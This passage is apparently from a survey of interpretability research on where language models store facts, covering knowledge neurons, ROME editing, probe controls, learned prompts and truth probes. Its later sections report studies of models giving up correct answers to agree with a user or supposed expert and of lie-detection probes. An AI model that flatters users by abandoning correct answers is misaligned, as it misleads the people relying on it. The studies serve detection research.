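The main experimental evidence for this view comes from *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, in which Jingcheng Niu and three colleagues tested both knowledge neurons and ROME. They first applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. Grammar is a convenient test because the wrong answer is well defined, whereas a question about Canada's capital has countless wrong answers.

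Niu and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", which differ only in whether the determiner agrees with the noun. They put each of the pairs' 283 combinations of determiner and noun into 1,000 sentences and searched BERT for neurons with a strong effect on the determiner. They found the same neuron for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". They found another for most of the singular combinations and none of the plural ones. Like the knowledge neurons for facts, the neurons for agreement were mostly in BERT's top layers.

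When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, plural words became less probable and most singular words became more probable. The effect extended to words that had not been used in the search, such as "several", "both" and "every". The probability of "scattered" also fell significantly. That word can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plural ones. The researchers conclude that the neuron's effects reflect how often words occur together as well as grammatical number.

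The edits changed the probabilities greatly but rarely changed which word BERT rated more probable. One edit roughly tripled the probability of "that" and cut the probability of "those" to about 39% of its earlier value. If "those" had started at 0.10 and "that" at 0.001, the new values would be 0.039 and 0.003, and "those" would still be about 13 times as probable. The table shows how often BERT gave the grammatical determiner the higher probability in four sets of sentences.

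| Sentences | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular nouns | 100 | 94.8 |
| Irregular nouns | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| Regular nouns with an adjective | 97.1 | 94.4 |
| Irregular nouns with an adjective | 97.4 | 95.4 |

The edits thus overturned at most 5.2% of the grammatical predictions. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues, who measured how often editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer. On CounterFact, 47.86% of edits succeeded in Google's T5-XL, but only 1.66% did in GPT-J. On another set of facts, the figures were 22.51% and 11.34%.

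Niu and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism may handle both grammar and facts. To compare the two, they measured how similar the neurons' scores were from one prompt to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. In BERT, the similarity for agreement between determiner and noun was between 0.55 and 0.67, well within the range for factual relations, 0.21 to 0.87. The GPT-2 results fit the suggestion less well, because the similarity was at most 0.24 for agreement and at least 0.27 for every factual relation. The resemblance between grammar and facts may therefore be partly specific to BERT.

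### What a ROME edit leaves unchanged

ROME changes the answer to the edited prompt almost every time, and the model usually gives the new answer to a paraphrased prompt too. Niu and colleagues tested whether the model also stays consistent with the edit when the fact is reversed or expressed with a synonym. If an edited model gives Rome as the capital of Canada, it should complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada" rather than "Italy". If it places the philosopher Anaxagoras in the field of linguistics, it should call him a linguist. They made 703 edits of the first kind in the table below, 234 of the second and 568 of the third. The table gives the percentage of successes and one example for each kind.

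| Edit | What should also change | GPT-2 XL: edited prompt | GPT-2 XL: related prompt | Llama-2-7B: edited prompt | Llama-2-7B: related prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa → Rome | Rome is the capital of Italy → Canada | 99.8 | 25.2 | 100 | 33.6 |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada → Italy | The capital of Italy is Rome → Ottawa | 96.4 | 23.7 | 100 | 33.4 |
| Anaxagoras works in the field of philosophy → linguistics | Anaxagoras is a philosopher → linguist | 99.8 | 52.4 | 100 | 58.4 |

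Some edits failed to carry over to similar sentences. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer", but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Another edit made it write "The authors near the taxi drivers is", but it still used a plural verb when the subject was "pilots".

Niu and colleagues also repeated causal tracing on grammar. For facts, the MLP modules had mattered most at an early site and attention at a late one. This pattern disappeared for determiner-noun agreement and reversed for subject-verb agreement, where attention had its strongest effect around layer 25 and the MLP modules had theirs in layers 30 to 35. So even if the two-step account is right for facts, it doesn't describe how GPT-2 XL chooses words in general.

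### Does it follow that MLP weights hold no knowledge?

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP modules store not knowledge but "token expression patterns", meaning regularities about which tokens appear in which contexts. People can often interpret these patterns, but they don't correspond to facts or rules of grammar, and the rest of the model determines the final word.

The 5.2% ceiling gives only limited support to this conclusion. If a model spreads a fact or a rule over hundreds of neurons, switching off one or two should have only a weak effect. ROME, which rewrites a whole matrix, rarely failed on the edited prompt, so the low scores are evidence against storage in small sets of neurons but not against storage in MLP modules.

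The reversal test is also less decisive than it looks. An edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada doesn't change what the model has learned about Italy. For the model to pass, the edit would also have to remove the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, which the model may store under a different key. Similarly, if a library has one catalogue by author and another by title, correcting a card in one leaves the other wrong, but the library still holds the information in an inconvenient form.

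Synonyms pose a harder problem for the view that the modules store facts. "Toothache" and "tooth pain" mean the same thing, so a store organised by meaning should give the same result for both. But the problem may come from ROME, which writes the new answer under a key computed from one phrase, whereas a model learns its own facts from many different sentences. An edit could therefore be narrower than the knowledge it replaces. A score of 52% is also not a complete failure, because an unedited model should usually prefer "philosopher".

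The conclusion also depends on what one means by knowledge. Niu and colleagues use a traditional standard, by which someone who knows a fact must also accept it in equivalent words. By a looser standard, storing the fact might just mean having a pattern that produces "Seattle" across many wordings. Their results show convincingly that the search for knowledge neurons doesn't pick out facts in particular and that ROME edits have a narrow reach, but not that MLP weights contain no knowledge.

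*Knowledge Localization* is more moderate in its criticism. It argues that the assumption that a few neurons store each fact may be too rigid, and that it neglects attention's role in expressing facts. Niu and colleagues likewise want researchers to study the model's whole decision-making circuit, and they expect a more complete account to give better control over what models write.

### When an internal state represents something

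Philosophers have tried to define more exactly when part of a model represents something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes that a set of hidden states represents a property if the states carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and a state can misrepresent the property.

A probe that succeeds on new examples is enough for the first condition. To test the second, a researcher has to alter a hidden state h so that it carries less information about the property. If g is a probe and a(h) is the altered state, the requirement is

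H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A probe that gives "singular" 99% and "plural" 1% has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and one that gives each 50% has an entropy of 1 bit. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the state, so the inequality must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for them. Probes for other properties should give almost the same results as before.

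The output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number makes both equally likely, the model was probably using it. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the change affected tense and left number intact.

Misrepresentation matters because researchers also want to explain a model's errors. In Harding's example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the hidden state until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the misrepresentation helps to explain the error.

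BERT's plural neuron may not meet these conditions. Switching it off changed the probabilities of singular and plural words as expected, but also lowered the probability of "scattered", for which grammatical number is irrelevant. According to Harding, an effect like this suggests that the intervention disturbed some other property. The neuron clearly influences which words BERT predicts, but these results don't establish that it represents grammatical number.

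Philosophers disagree about the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to the first two but rejects the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three conditions to a small network that compares pairs of inputs, such as two faces that may or may not show the same expression. When part of the network misrepresents two different inputs as the same, that helps explain why the network gives the wrong label.

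Even if a model met all three conditions, that would not fully explain the model. Harding treats the conditions as building blocks for a theory, and says that showing a model uses some information is a first step in explaining its success. In practice, the evidence will also be a matter of degree, since nobody can test every possible probe or control for every other property.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

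Nobody has a full explanation of how a language model works, so researchers can't check a partial explanation against it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a machine that engineers already understand completely. They applied standard methods of brain research to a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console.

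The processor had 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording removed them one at a time and checked whether the console could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. Transistors carry out simple functions, such as those in a circuit that adds numbers, and none of them is specific to a game. But because some were necessary for only one game, a careless researcher might have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

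Their other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although these transistors had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity contained signals that matched the processor's clock and its switching between reading and writing. These signals were real, as are the properties a probe finds in hidden states, but they revealed little about how the processor computes.

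*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had made a similar argument, building on a biologist's essay about how to study a radio. In this satire, an engineer traces the parts and draws a circuit diagram, while a biologist collects a hundred radios, removes one transistor from each and notes which ones buzz.

The comparison with language models is only partial. Jonas and Kording removed transistors while the processor started a whole game, which involves many kinds of computation. They say the experiment could have been more informative if they had isolated a single function. A prompt about one capital city comes closer to isolating one, and activation patching can insert a specific alternative value instead of destroying a part. But the Donkey Kong transistor also passed a test of specificity, because there were only two other games to compare. Dai and colleagues likewise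 found that erasing the neurons for places of birth barely affected other factual relations, but we can't infer from this what else those neurons do.

### A cause that one can change is part of an explanation

A defender of localisation can accept all these results and still reject the stronger conclusion. On one common account of causal explanation, we explain an outcome by identifying what would have to change for it to be different. A mechanic who finds a cut brake line has explained why the car didn't stop, even if she says nothing about hydraulics. Similarly, the contents of certain MLP weights help to explain why GPT-2 XL answers "Seattle" rather than "Paris". They don't explain how the model composes a paragraph about the Space Needle, but that is a different question.

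A critic can answer that the Donkey Kong transistor is also a cause that one can change, since removing it stops the game from starting. If that counts as an explanation, the standard is too low. The defender's best response is that a useful causal explanation has to hold under a range of conditions. Jonas and Kording criticize the transistor finding on these grounds, because the transistor's apparent role is unlikely to carry over to other games. By this measure, ROME does well on paraphrases and badly on reversals, so what it reveals about a model seems to be a partial explanation with known limits.

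Defenders also point out that in most sciences, locating something comes before explaining it. Geneticists often learn that a stretch of DNA affects a disease before they know what that stretch does. Even Jonas and Kording describe localisation as an early step towards understanding, and they could run their simulation only because others had mapped every transistor and connection. However, a search can also mislead researchers. Niu and colleagues, for instance, followed Dai and colleagues in adjusting the threshold until only a few neurons remained, so their search would have returned only a few even if the model relied on many.

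### What would settle the matter

Critics would want an account of each step from prompt to text that correctly predicts what the model does with new prompts, including reversed and reworded ones. Jonas and Kording mention a stricter standard, by which someone understands part of a system once they can replace it with an artificial part. For a language model, a researcher might replace the MLP modules that supply capitals with a handwritten table of countries and cities. If the model still wrote about capitals just as before, most critics would have to accept that she understood what those modules do.

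Defenders would have to give up a claim about a particular location if edits elsewhere worked just as well, or if the location's effect disappeared whenever someone reworded the question. They could still hold the general view that causes explain their effects, but they could no longer use that location as an example.

Both sides could also accept experiments in which rival accounts predict different results, such as holding the later modules fixed in the Marovian example. Researchers have run such experiments on the recall of single facts. To explain why a model mentions the capital at all, they would have to run them on texts in which the model chooses its own topic and wording.

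## Do probes and learned prompts find knowledge or supply it?

Researchers train both probes and learned prompts on examples whose answers they already have. When a probe or prompt gets a new case right, the answer may come from the language model or from a pattern in those examples. In the LAMA benchmark, French is the correct answer to 60% of the questions about people's native languages. A prompt that makes a model always answer "French" would score 60% on these questions, even if the model had learned nothing about the people.

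### Probes that can memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Suppose a researcher has trained a probe to read a word's part of speech from its hidden state. For the control task, she gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a verb and "run" as a preposition wherever they occur. Nothing in the language model's training could have prepared it for these labels. A probe can still do well on new sentences, because it has seen most of their words before and can memorise a label for each. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

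selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The figures in this table are invented.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95 | 65 | 30 |
| Small neural network | 96 | 90 | 6 |

The neural network probe is slightly more accurate, but its result is weaker evidence about the language model. A probe that can memorise arbitrary labels for most words could also have memorised which words are usually nouns.

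Hewitt and Liang saw this pattern in ELMo, a language model that came shortly before BERT. Linear probes and small neural networks predicted parts of speech with about the same accuracy, but the linear probes were much more selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second but less selective, so which layer seems to represent parts of speech better depends on the measure.

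Selectivity exposes probes that memorise words, but a probe can also learn a rule. English words that end in "-ing" are often verbs, and a probe could learn this from its training examples if the hidden states reveal the spelling. The rule would not help predict random labels, so selectivity would be high even though the part of speech came from the probe's own rule.

The method is also harder to apply to facts. If a researcher shuffles the labels "true" and "false" among unrelated statements, no probe can beat chance on new statements, so every successful truth probe looks selective. A more demanding control would assign the random labels to something that recurs across statements, such as the countries they mention.

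### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, objected to judging probes by their accuracy. Probes often do almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, or on random labels as on real ones, unless researchers restrict the probe's size or its training data. Voita and Titov therefore measured how much effort a probe needs to reach a given accuracy.

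Imagine two people who both have the hidden states for 800 statements, but only one of whom has the labels. She wants to send the labels to the other person in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 100 at a cost of one bit each, and both of them train the same probe on these. For the next block she needs to send only what the probe gets wrong or is unsure about, which takes −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gives probability p. They then retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue. The total, known as the online code length, is

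L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible labels. The table compares two imaginary sets of hidden states, with the typical probability that the probe gives to the right label.

| Labels to send | States A: probability | States A: bits | States B: probability | States B: bits |
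|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.55 | 86 |
| Next 200 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.70 | 103 |
| Last 400 | 0.98 | 12 | 0.98 | 12 |
| Total | | 142 | | 301 |

By the last block, the probe does equally well on both sets, so a test of final accuracy would show no difference. But the code for B is more than twice as long, because the probe needed many more examples to reach that accuracy. With A, the hidden states already encoded most of what the probe needed.

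Code length thus accounts for what the probe learns, so researchers no longer have to decide in advance how large a probe is too large. They still have to choose a type of probe and the block sizes, and both choices affect the result. A short code also doesn't prove that the hidden states contain the property itself, because the probe will also learn quickly if they only make a closely related cue easy to read.

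### Information that was in the sentence already

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. A model with fixed parameters computes a hidden state H from its input X and from nothing else. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then implies for any label Y that

I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A hidden state therefore can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar or truth than the sentence itself does. Alain and Bengio had made the same point about photographs.

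For example, naming Paris or Rome as the capital of France or Italy gives four possible statements. If one number records the country (0 for France, 1 for Italy) and another records the city (0 for Paris, 1 for Rome), a statement is true when the two numbers match. A linear probe on these two numbers can classify at most three of the four statements correctly. If a layer of the model computes a third number, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, a linear probe on that number can classify all four correctly. The mutual information with the true-or-false label is one bit in both cases, because someone who knows the two capitals can work out the label from either the first two numbers or the third.

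The condition "someone who knows the two capitals" matters because mutual information assumes an ideal reader who already has the rule connecting statements with labels. For facts, that rule is the knowledge researchers are looking for. In a language model it would have to be in the parameters, which the inequality treats as fixed. The argument therefore refutes the claim that layer 20 contains more information about truth than the prompt, but not the claim that layer 20 has put the information into a form that a simple reader can use.

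Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, even a complex one, because any probe gives only a lower bound on the information in a hidden state. For comparison, they apply a control function that removes information from the hidden state, for example by reducing it to a vector for the word alone. Choosing the most accurate probe makes sense for estimating mutual information, but it is risky for facts because a powerful probe with enough examples could learn the capitals by itself.

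### Prompts trained on an empty network

Zhong and colleagues found that the facts used to train AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt help predict the test answers, even though the test facts are different. They tried two methods that use no language model. Always giving each relation's most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3% on LAMA. A classifier that also counted which answers go with which words in the subject's name scored 24.6%. It learned that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA, and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

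To test whether learned prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues trained them on a copy of BERT with random parameters, which contains no facts. On a set of questions that suited several models' vocabularies, OptiPrompt scored 19.9% with the random network and 50.8% with the real BERT. The 30.9-point difference is close to the 30.6% that handwritten prompts scored on these questions. The match is partly a coincidence, since BERT may also know some of the facts that the random network guessed. Still, OptiPrompt's lead over handwritten prompts clearly doesn't measure how many more facts it found in BERT.

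AutoPrompt got nothing right with the random network, but in a trained model, words already have associations that a prompt can trigger. The prompt "X freaking genre orchestra fiction acid ___", which seemed to draw out so much knowledge about musicians, makes BERT answer "jazz" more than 95% of the time. Another AutoPrompt prompt produces "bishop" for every person in LAMA's questions about positions. Even Jiang and colleagues' gentler method has this problem. Changing "X has the position of ___" to "X has the position of a ___" raised the share of people BERT called bishops from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the true share was 27.3%.

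Zhong and colleagues then divided the LAMA facts into easy and hard ones. A fact is easy if the word-counting classifier gets it right, or if a BERT model with random parameters or random word vectors gets it right after training on the example facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over relations.

| Prompts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
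| Mined or paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beats handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but by only 2.4 on hard ones. On hard questions about musical genre, both scored 0.3%. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on hard facts, which is better evidence that it brings out something BERT has learned. Learned prompts almost certainly do so for capitals, since they got around 60% right even though only 3 of the 935 facts are easy.

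The division is only approximate. BERT may have stored some of the easy facts, and a better guessing method might get some of the hard ones right. Zhong and colleagues note that a single correct answer could come from a common label, a clue in the name or real information about the person, and that their controls can't distinguish these sources.

### Guessing the right kind of answer

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, extended this suspicion to handwritten prompts. When they hid the subject, so that BERT had to complete "___ was born in ___", the overall distribution of its answers stayed much the same. They also built a test in which every answer to a relation was equally common, and BERT still tended to predict the answers it had predicted most often on LAMA. They concluded that the prompt often determines the answer more than the subject does, and that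 prompts seem good when the answers they tend to produce happen to be common in the test.

They also studied two popular ways of helping a model. Putting a few solved examples before the question helped mainly by showing BERT what type of answer to give, such as a city instead of a year. Adding a relevant passage helped mainly when the passage gave away the answer. A prompt can thus raise the score by narrowing down the candidates, without making BERT any better at choosing among cities.

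When a test's answers are evenly distributed, guessing a common answer doesn't raise the score, but guessing from someone's name still can. Most current tests also avoid learned prompts. But a researcher who puts solved examples before each question, or picks the highest-scoring of many wordings, lets the prompt supply a little of the knowledge being tested.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers worry less about common answers with truth probes, because they can include equal numbers of true and false statements. But the probe may learn something that only coincides with truth in its training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes of the kind Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" failed on negated versions of the same statements.

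A simplified example shows how a probe can be nearly perfect on ordinary statements and useless on negated ones. The first number in a hidden state is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the city is the country's capital and −1 if it isn't, whether or not the statement is negated. The last three columns give the scores from probes with different weights, where a positive score means "true".

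| Statement | Label | h | Weights (0, 1) | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | false | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | false | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lyon is not the capital of France | true | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

All three probes classify the first two statements correctly, so training only on statements without "not" gives no reason to prefer one probe to another. On the negated statements, the first probe is always wrong, the second can't classify them, and the third is always right. *Truth is Universal* explains why probes fail on negated statements in a similar way, but with two directions in the hidden states instead of one. Training on statements with and without "not" lets a probe find the direction that works for both.

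A probe that fails on a new kind of statement may have learned the wrong direction even though a better one was available. To show that the information itself is missing, a researcher has to train a new probe on data that includes such statements and check whether it fails too.

### Misspelt, reordered and translated statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) set out to do this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They took Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of exam-style questions, and changed the wording while trying to keep the meaning. They added spelling mistakes and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the sentences, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes for every altered version, some linear and some small neural networks. They also showed the models six solved examples and then asked them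 directly whether each statement was correct.

Their measure of success, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the original simple statements, all three methods reached at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. Training may explain part of the probes' success, because the training and test data included statements on the same topics, whereas Azaria and Mitchell had tested each probe on a topic absent from its training data. But asking the model directly worked as well without a trained probe, so the model must have supplied much of the information.

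The AUC then fell as the wording became stranger. A probe retrained on misspelt statements could have found the truth direction if spelling mistakes had merely moved it. When the retrained probe also does worse, the hidden states at that layer separate true from false less clearly, at least for that type of probe and that amount of training data. Restricting the exam questions to those the model had answered correctly in a standard test raised the AUC, but it still fell about as fast when the wording changed.

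Negation had a different effect, lowering the AUC for direct questions while the retrained probes did as well as before. Haller and colleagues infer that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the probe, not the underlying representation. But the result shows only that the hidden states kept the relevant information, not necessarily that they encode the truth of the negated sentence. If every statement in the training data contains "not", a probe can succeed by detecting whether the city is the capital and reversing the answer, as the weights (0, −1) would do in the table above.

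Haller and colleagues attribute the decline to unfamiliarity, which they measure by perplexity. For a text of N tokens, this is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If a spelling mistake reduces one of these probabilities to 1/10,000, the perplexity rises to about 56. Researchers can compute perplexity for any open model, but few developers publish their training data.

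Because the training data for the OLMo models is public, Haller and colleagues could check how well perplexity tracks unfamiliar wording. They counted how often each run of six tokens in a statement occurred in the data. Across 12 versions of the simple statements, these counts had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity, and probes did worse on versions with rarer wording by either measure. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable rough guide to unfamiliarity, at least for OLMo.

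It doesn't explain the whole effect, though. Translation lowered the AUC sharply without any measurable rise in perplexity. The decline was not generally steeper for subjects with unusual wording either. It was steep for world history questions, which had low perplexity but were about ten times as long as sociology questions. Spelling mistakes can also make a name unrecognisable or turn one number into another, so the model may fail to read the statement even though it still has the fact. The results show that truth probes depend heavily on wording, but there is less support for the claim that the model's knowledge is itself brittle.

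The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty. Haller and colleagues tested six layers, picked the one where probes worked best on the original statements, and used it for the altered ones too, although a model might need more layers to make sense of a misspelt sentence. In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, none of the six was between layer 28 and the last eight layers. The probes' AUC on simple statements fell faster in this model than in the 8B model, yet the larger model's answers to direct questions got worse more slowly. This may be because the larger model makes sense of the altered statements in layers that nobody probed.

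For some models, AUC hardly declined. Gemma-3-4B's slope relating AUC to perplexity was close to zero for most datasets and methods. This may mean that its truth representations are robust, but a probe that does poorly from the start also has little room to get worse. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of one comparison for this reason, since its AUC was only 0.59 before they changed the wording.

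### One truth direction or several

Azizian and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that truth probes for different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that such findings are compatible with a general truth direction. They propose that hidden states contain some directions that separate true from false in almost every area, some that do so in only one area, and many in between.

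In one study, a linear probe trained on Llama-3.3-70B with any one of five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. The five kinds were definitions, facts about the world, logical claims, facts within fiction, and judgements about right and wrong. But most of these probes failed on two tests of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55.

The first test concerned sycophancy, which here means giving up an answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again after an introduction in which a supposed expert gave a different answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases. The team counted these switches as lies, which is debatable because the model may have treated the expert's opinion as evidence. In the second test, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements broke this instruction, so the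 team labelled them as lies.

A single linear probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every one of them, including both tests of lying. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist and that probes trained on one area fail to find them. But training could also produce this result by combining separate features. Suppose that true and false statements have the hidden states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one area, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. A probe trained on the first area has the weights (1, 0) and gives every statement in the second a score of zero. A probe trained on both can use the weights (1, 1) and classify every statement correctly, even though the two areas have no truth direction in common.

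The labels for the pretending test add to this doubt. They are the opposite of the facts, so a probe that followed truth alone would get them backwards. A probe that succeeds on both this test and ordinary statements must also be sensitive to what the instruction requires.

Besides joint training, Ying and colleagues removed the directions that worked everywhere and trained new probes on what was left. These did well in their own area but only about as well as chance in most others, so some directions are specific to one area. In another experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. Probes for the remaining kinds still worked on their own data and carried over to some of the other kinds but not the rest. This is hard to explain with either one universal direction or entirely separate ones.

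They also found a flaw in how earlier researchers had compared probes. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights. It treats all the numbers in a hidden state alike, although many of them hardly vary and so hardly affect any probe's decisions. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

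Two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they look like near opposites. But if their two inputs are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.0001, the cosine weighted by these variances is +0.98, and the probes nearly always agree. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred from one dataset to the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Nearly perpendicular weights are therefore poor evidence that two probes read different things.

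The failure on sycophancy seems to come partly from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Before this training, probes for the other kinds of truth reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but afterwards they reached only 0.59 and 0.62 respectively. Ying and colleagues also consider whether their general directions are just combinations of specific ones. When they added directions to the hidden states of Llama-8B, most of the specific ones slightly increased its preference for right answers, while the general one slightly reduced it. A developer who wants to detect falsehoods may not care whether a general direction was already in the model or the probe built it from specific ones, but the difference matters to the claim that the model has a single concept of truth.

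### Following one probe through a conversation

Another way to learn what a probe detects is to freeze it and see what changes its score. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's first answer to a quiz question was correct, then kept them fixed while a simulated user asked again, agreed, or proposed a different answer. If such a probe tracks truth, its score should stay low as long as the model keeps giving a wrong answer.

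With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the probe's score, its estimate that the answer was correct, rose instead. The model answered 80 different questions incorrectly, then did so again when the user asked it to repeat itself, and the score rose on 79 of them. It also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer. Tran concludes that the score tracks whether the model sticks to an answer. If the answers a model sticks to are more often correct, this would also explain why the probe worked at first.

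Two controls support this reading for Qwen2.5-7B. Tran retrained the probe without the questions he used to test it, and the average rise was still 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Probes trained on shuffled labels showed almost no rise. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise that also survived both controls. Four other models would have seemed to confirm the finding without the controls, but the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed when the probe was tested on new questions. On three of these four, between 29% and 59% of the probes trained on shuffled labels had shown as large a rise as the probe trained on the real labels.

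## Does the model use, and say, what can be read from it?

A probe can pass every control and still read information that the model doesn't use. In the Marovian example, the probe identified Delsk as the capital, but deleting the information the probe relied on left the model's output unchanged. Information that a model does use may still never appear in its answers. A probe's accuracy can't show whether the model uses the information or states it, so researchers have had to design other experiments.

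### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one experiment, they trained only on pairs of sentences in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 pairs in all. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

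The table gives the accuracy of probes on one of these networks, a pre-transformer type that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs (%) | Trained on pairs where the property never varied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

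Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61%. But that is still better than chance, and whether tense had varied in the training data again made almost no difference.

Ravichander and colleagues then tested whether a network would encode pure noise. They trained it to tell whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c had nothing to do with the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states did the task equally well but encoded the c less clearly, so spare capacity seems to be part of the explanation.

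Few properties of a text are useless to a language model in this sense, because almost any of them sometimes helps it predict what follows. But a property that helps with some predictions may play no part in the one a researcher wants to explain.

### Removing a property from BERT

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove the property and see how the model's behavior changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with the smaller BERT model and measured how well it still predicted words.

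They first train a linear probe for the property, with weights w. From each hidden state h, they then subtract the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

After this step, w · h′ is zero for every hidden state, so the probe can no longer tell the states apart. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so the researchers train one on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. If the property has several labels, each round removes one direction per label.

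The four statements about capitals used earlier to train a truth probe also show what can go wrong. That probe had the weights (−1, 1).

| Statement | Label | h | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Rome is the capital of Italy | true | (3, 5) | (4, 4) |
| Lyon is the capital of France | false | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Milan is the capital of Italy | false | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) |

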